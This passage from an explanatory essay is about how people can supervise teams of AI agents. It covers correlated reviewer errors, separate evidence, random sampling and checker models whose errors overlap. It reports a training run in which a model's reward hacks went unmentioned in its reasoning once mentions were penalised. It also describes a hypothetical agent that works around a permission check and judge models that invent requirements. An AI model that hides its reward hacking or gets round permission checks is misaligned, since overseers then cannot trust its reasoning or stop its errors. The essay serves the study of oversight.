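When reviewers rely on the same summary, their misses can easily be highly correlated. Suppose the summary omits 10 percent of faults, and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the faults it mentions. Each reviewer then misses 20 percent of all faults, and two reviewers both miss 11.1 percent, which corresponds to an r of 0.44. A third reviewer would lower the share that everyone misses only to 10.1 percent, whereas three reviewers who each missed 20 percent independently would all miss only 0.8 percent. Adding more reviewers can't lower the share below 10 percent,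 even if they all work as hard as they would alone, because they can't find omitted faults by reading the summary.

### When written reasoning leaves things out

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. A supervisor who reads this reasoning may learn that an agent is about to do something wrong. But Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that the written reasoning can leave out what led to the answer. A training run at Google shows that training can make these omissions worse.

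Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by reward hacking less or by mentioning it less.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. It also states that the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

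If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A supervisor who tracked the model's words would have thought that the problem had more than halved.

This was a small run, not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

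Written reasoning is still worth reading, because even at the end of the run the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. If agent 7 writes that it is working around a permission check, Imran has a good reason to look. He learns much less when it writes nothing of the kind, even if Ruth and Dana read the same text. The text may also cover less of the process in future. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique for working partly outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

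### Can a team stay informed and lose control?

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that AI agents undermine an assumption behind team situation awareness. The usual theory is that people gradually come to agree by comparing what they expected with what happened and correcting their understanding. But an agent can change its plan halfway through a task and produce fluent explanations that are hard to verify. Its developer can also change its model, instructions or tools, so that the "same" agent behaves differently next week.

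Lou and colleagues conclude that a team can agree about the state of a task while losing control over how the agent decides what to do. They call this "oversight decoupling". They also think repeated updating may widen the gap between the people and the agent instead of closing it.

Whether awareness can be decoupled from control depends partly on how awareness is defined. Situation awareness includes projection, so if Dana can't anticipate what the agents will do next, Endsley could reply that Dana lacks awareness, rather than having awareness without control. Lou and colleagues include projection too, and their argument still holds in a narrower form. Dana's projection may be right at two o'clock and wrong at three because an agent has changed its plan, and she can't see the change because her screen shows only finished work. Google's training run is some evidence that a model's text may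 not match its behaviour, but it involved a model in training and no team of supervisors.

The claim about updating combines two problems. Suppose each review removes half of the team's misunderstanding, and the remainder grows before the next review because the agent builds on it. If the remainder grows by half, a misunderstanding of size 100 falls to 50 at the first review, rises to 75 before the second, and then falls to about 38. If the remainder triples, the misunderstanding falls from 100 to 50, rises to 150, falls to 75 and rises to 225. The misunderstanding grows overall in the second case, but the reviews still help, and more frequent reviews would help more.

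Updating does harm only if a review adds to the misunderstanding. Suppose Imran asks agent 7 what is in the folder, and it wrongly answers that the customers are invented. Imran then adds "The test folder is safe to open" to the instructions for all twelve agents. The other eleven now have a person's approval for agent 7's mistake. Lou and colleagues describe this kind of loop, in which an agent adapts to human responses that its own earlier output shaped.

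Lou and colleagues support part of this by citing research in which early advice from an algorithm anchored people's reasoning and made them search less for errors. But they do not measure whether a gap grows over many rounds of work with an agent. Although they write "we find" in the abstract, their paper is a commentary with no new data, and they end up posing their main claims as research questions. They also consider only one person and one agent.

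Lou and colleagues suggest requiring fresh approval before an agent goes beyond its original task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to outside tools. This would probably have caught agent 7's request for the folder, as long as the agent was not the one deciding what counted as going beyond its task. The company can also reduce the uncertainty by keeping the same model for longer and telling supervisors about every change it makes.

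### Which teams researchers have studied

Lou and colleagues leave larger teams to future research, and so far few experiments on human-AI teams have studied them. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classifies 53 experimental papers from before April 2025. In 34 of them, one person worked with one AI system. Others had several people with one AI system, or one person with several. None had several people with several AI systems, which is the billing team's situation.

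Hughes and Habli grouped the teams by how the members depended on each other, whether they could swap roles, who led and who communicated with whom. In the largest group, with 18 studies, an AI system advised a person who made the decision. The second largest, with 11, had teams of three or more whose members had different roles and worked closely together. Three smaller groups had a total of 13 studies, many of which involved games. Across the whole sample, the most common goal was to win a game.

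No team in the sample had members who worked separately and then pooled their results, as two radiologists in Germany do when they first read a mammogram. The literature therefore provides little evidence on the arrangement that would best protect supervisors from a shared error. Hughes and Habli also warn that findings may not transfer from one type of team to another. An experiment on whether one person accepts a recommendation can't show whether three supervisors should read the same summary.

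The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Hughes and Habli included only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in their title or keywords, which excluded work that used other terms, such as the experiments in which pairs of people supervised 24 robots. They also treated the AI as a member of the team, whereas supervisors are responsible for watching and stopping it.

### When a shared record goes out of date

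In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) studied three groups using AI agents in long projects. In a seven-person machine-learning team, members believed they were pursuing the same objective but understood its priorities slightly differently, and often didn't notice until the next meeting. They also reported that agents increased the amount of code and analysis, so there was more that no one person understood.

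This somewhat supports Lou and colleagues' worry about divergence, but not the idea that updating makes it worse. The team's interpretations drifted apart between meetings, and the meetings brought them back together. The problem seems to have been too few meetings for the volume of work.

The researchers' own group kept its goals, specifications and 186 meeting transcripts in a repository that both people and agents could read. The agents consulted the goals first. But the group often changed its thinking in meetings and drafts without updating the goals, so an agent could faithfully follow an intention that people had abandoned. Agent 7 may have gone wrong in a similar way. Perhaps someone correctly noted in March that the test folder held only invented customers, a colleague copied real records into it in June, and every agent still reads the March note.

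A small scientific team found disagreements earlier because its agent asked structured questions one at a time, and members often worked out the answers together. Three people gave three different answers to one question, which exposed a disagreement that might have stayed hidden if the agent had just started work. But much of the discussion that resolved such disagreements never reached the agent's files, and when people handed work over, they often passed on the result without the reasons.

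Lindley and colleagues describe the process as a cycle in which people build a common understanding, act on it, gradually lose it and rebuild it. They recommend rebuilding it before what they call consequential moments, when people are about to act on a possibly outdated record and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. For the billing team, four o'clock is such a moment, so someone should check before then that the March note is still true. Lindley and colleagues also recommend recording the reasons for important decisions, showing who has to verify what, and making disagreements visible. They advise against recording everything, since people would have to read it.

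The researchers have not tested this framework. They studied four scientists, seven machine-learning researchers and their own group, all of whom were working with agents rather than supervising them. An AI system also helped analyse the interviews, so part of the evidence about working with AI relied on AI analysis. The researchers checked its suggestions against the raw data, which is a sensible precaution for supervisors too.

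### Giving supervisors separate evidence

Suppose Imran and Leila both rely on the summary described earlier, so that 11.1 percent of faults get past both. Imran then stops reading the summary and works from the code and the file records instead. This is harder, so he misses 30 percent of faults instead of 20. If his misses are now unrelated to Leila's, only 6 percent of faults get past both (0.3 × 0.2). Even if he missed half of all faults, the figure would be 10 percent, still lower than when they shared the summary. A less accurate second reviewer can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one if the less accurate reviewer uses separate evidence and the other relies on the same evidence as the rest of the team.

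The calculation is optimistic, because a fault that is hard for the summariser to recognise may also be hard for Imran. No experiment described here has tested whether separate evidence helps people who supervise AI agents. The navigation team on the Palau relied on separate evidence when it took bearings on several landmarks.

To apply it, the company could ask what produced each line on the supervisors' screens. The agent's explanation, its test and a summary of both would count as one source. Ruth could get the file server's own log of blocked requests, and Imran could get the code and a list of the folder's contents. Dana could keep the summary, since she needs a quick overview, and ask the other two whether their evidence supports it. Ruth and Imran should look at their own evidence before reading the summary.

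Separate evidence also brings back the team's original problem, since each person again sees only part of the situation. Ruth would learn from her log that the system blocked three requests, but not what was in the folder. The team would need time to combine what each person saw, and teams use a common summary largely to save that time.

### Checking the work directly

In Google's training run, only someone who examined the solutions as well as the reasoning could see the increase in unmentioned hacks. Supervisors can do the same with a random sample of the agents' work. The sample should come from the system's records, because an agent that chose its own examples could leave out the faulty ones without anyone noticing.

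If a share p of actions is faulty, a random sample of n actions contains at least one faulty action with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When 5 percent are faulty, a sample of 50 has a 92 percent chance of including one. When 1 percent are faulty, the chance is 39 percent, and the team would need a sample of about 300 to reach 95 percent. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect regular omissions in summaries, but a poor way to catch a single action that exposes customer data in time to stop it. The team would need to block such actions until somebody had checked them.

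The person checking also has to look at more than the agent's account of the sampled action. Imran could open the test folder and look up a few of the names in the real customer list, which would take minutes and settle the question.

An AI system can do some of this work. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains why a check can improve results even when the same model did the original work. The checker can concentrate on one claim at a time, compare several attempts, and use checklists that people have compiled from earlier failures. It can also look up a source or redo a calculation when the original attempts did not. These points explain how the method works and do not test each part separately, but they suggest that what a checker looks at may matter as much as which model it is.

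### Using a different model as the checker

Models seem to be too lenient with their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had produced them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were higher when the answer was its own, even after adjusting for how lenient each model was in general. This is a reason to have a different model check the answers.

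But different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one set of questions and 60 percent on another, about double the baseline or more. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If that pattern continues, a company that upgrades both its agents and its checker may get fewer errors, but the agents and checker may share more of those that remain.

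These percentages are not values of r in the formula, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes this. Among the pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, it counts those in which both models give the same wrong answer.

Taking a vote among several models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A majority vote of 15 models correctly answered 84.3 percent of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), while the best single model correctly answered 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option in 87 percent of cases on average.

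At least one of the 15 models was right on all but 1.6 percent of the questions, while the majority vote was wrong on 15.7 percent. So in about nine out of ten of the vote's errors, at least one model had the right answer. Supervisors could therefore treat disagreement between models as a reason to check the answer themselves instead of accepting the majority's. But models may also disagree on many questions where the majority is right, and people would have to check those too. Agreement between models is only limited reassurance. In a small sample of 46 difficult questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models, from two companies, were wrong on six.

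Models from different developers can also make the same errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using an auditor from another model family did not reduce the errors it shared with the main judge. The benefit depended on how much the auditing arrangement's errors differed from the judge's. Replacing the larger judge with the arrangement whose errors overlapped least with its own (an overlap score of 0.34) produced a gain of 10 points, while replacing it with the one whose errors overlapped most (0.65) produced a gain of 3. The experiment covered only six arrangements and two judges, so this pattern is only suggestive.

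Some models do fail in different ways. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that when checking coding work, GPT-5.4 tended to be strict and invent requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. But on research tasks, GPT-5.4 became more permissive and Claude stayed strict. A company that chose a model for its strictness in checking code could not assume it would be as strict on other tasks.

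*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes using a different model from other kinds of independence. A reviewer can also be independent because it has not seen the conversation that produced the work, does not remember earlier reviews, or is not subordinate to the model that wrote the work. The billing company could give its AI reviewer the code that agent 7 wrote without agent 7's explanation. The reviewer would then have to work out for itself what the folder holds, but it would still need to know the task to judge whether the code does it.

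The company can measure how much its own reviewers' errors overlap, for example by planting 100 faults and recording which ones Imran and the AI reviewer each miss. If each misses 20 and their errors are independent, about four faults should get past both. If 12 get past both, r is 0.5, and the AI reviewer is catching only eight of the 20 faults that Imran misses. Some of the planted faults should come with a convincing but false explanation from the agent, because two readers of the same explanation are most likely to miss those together. The test can still include only faults that somebody at the company has thought of.
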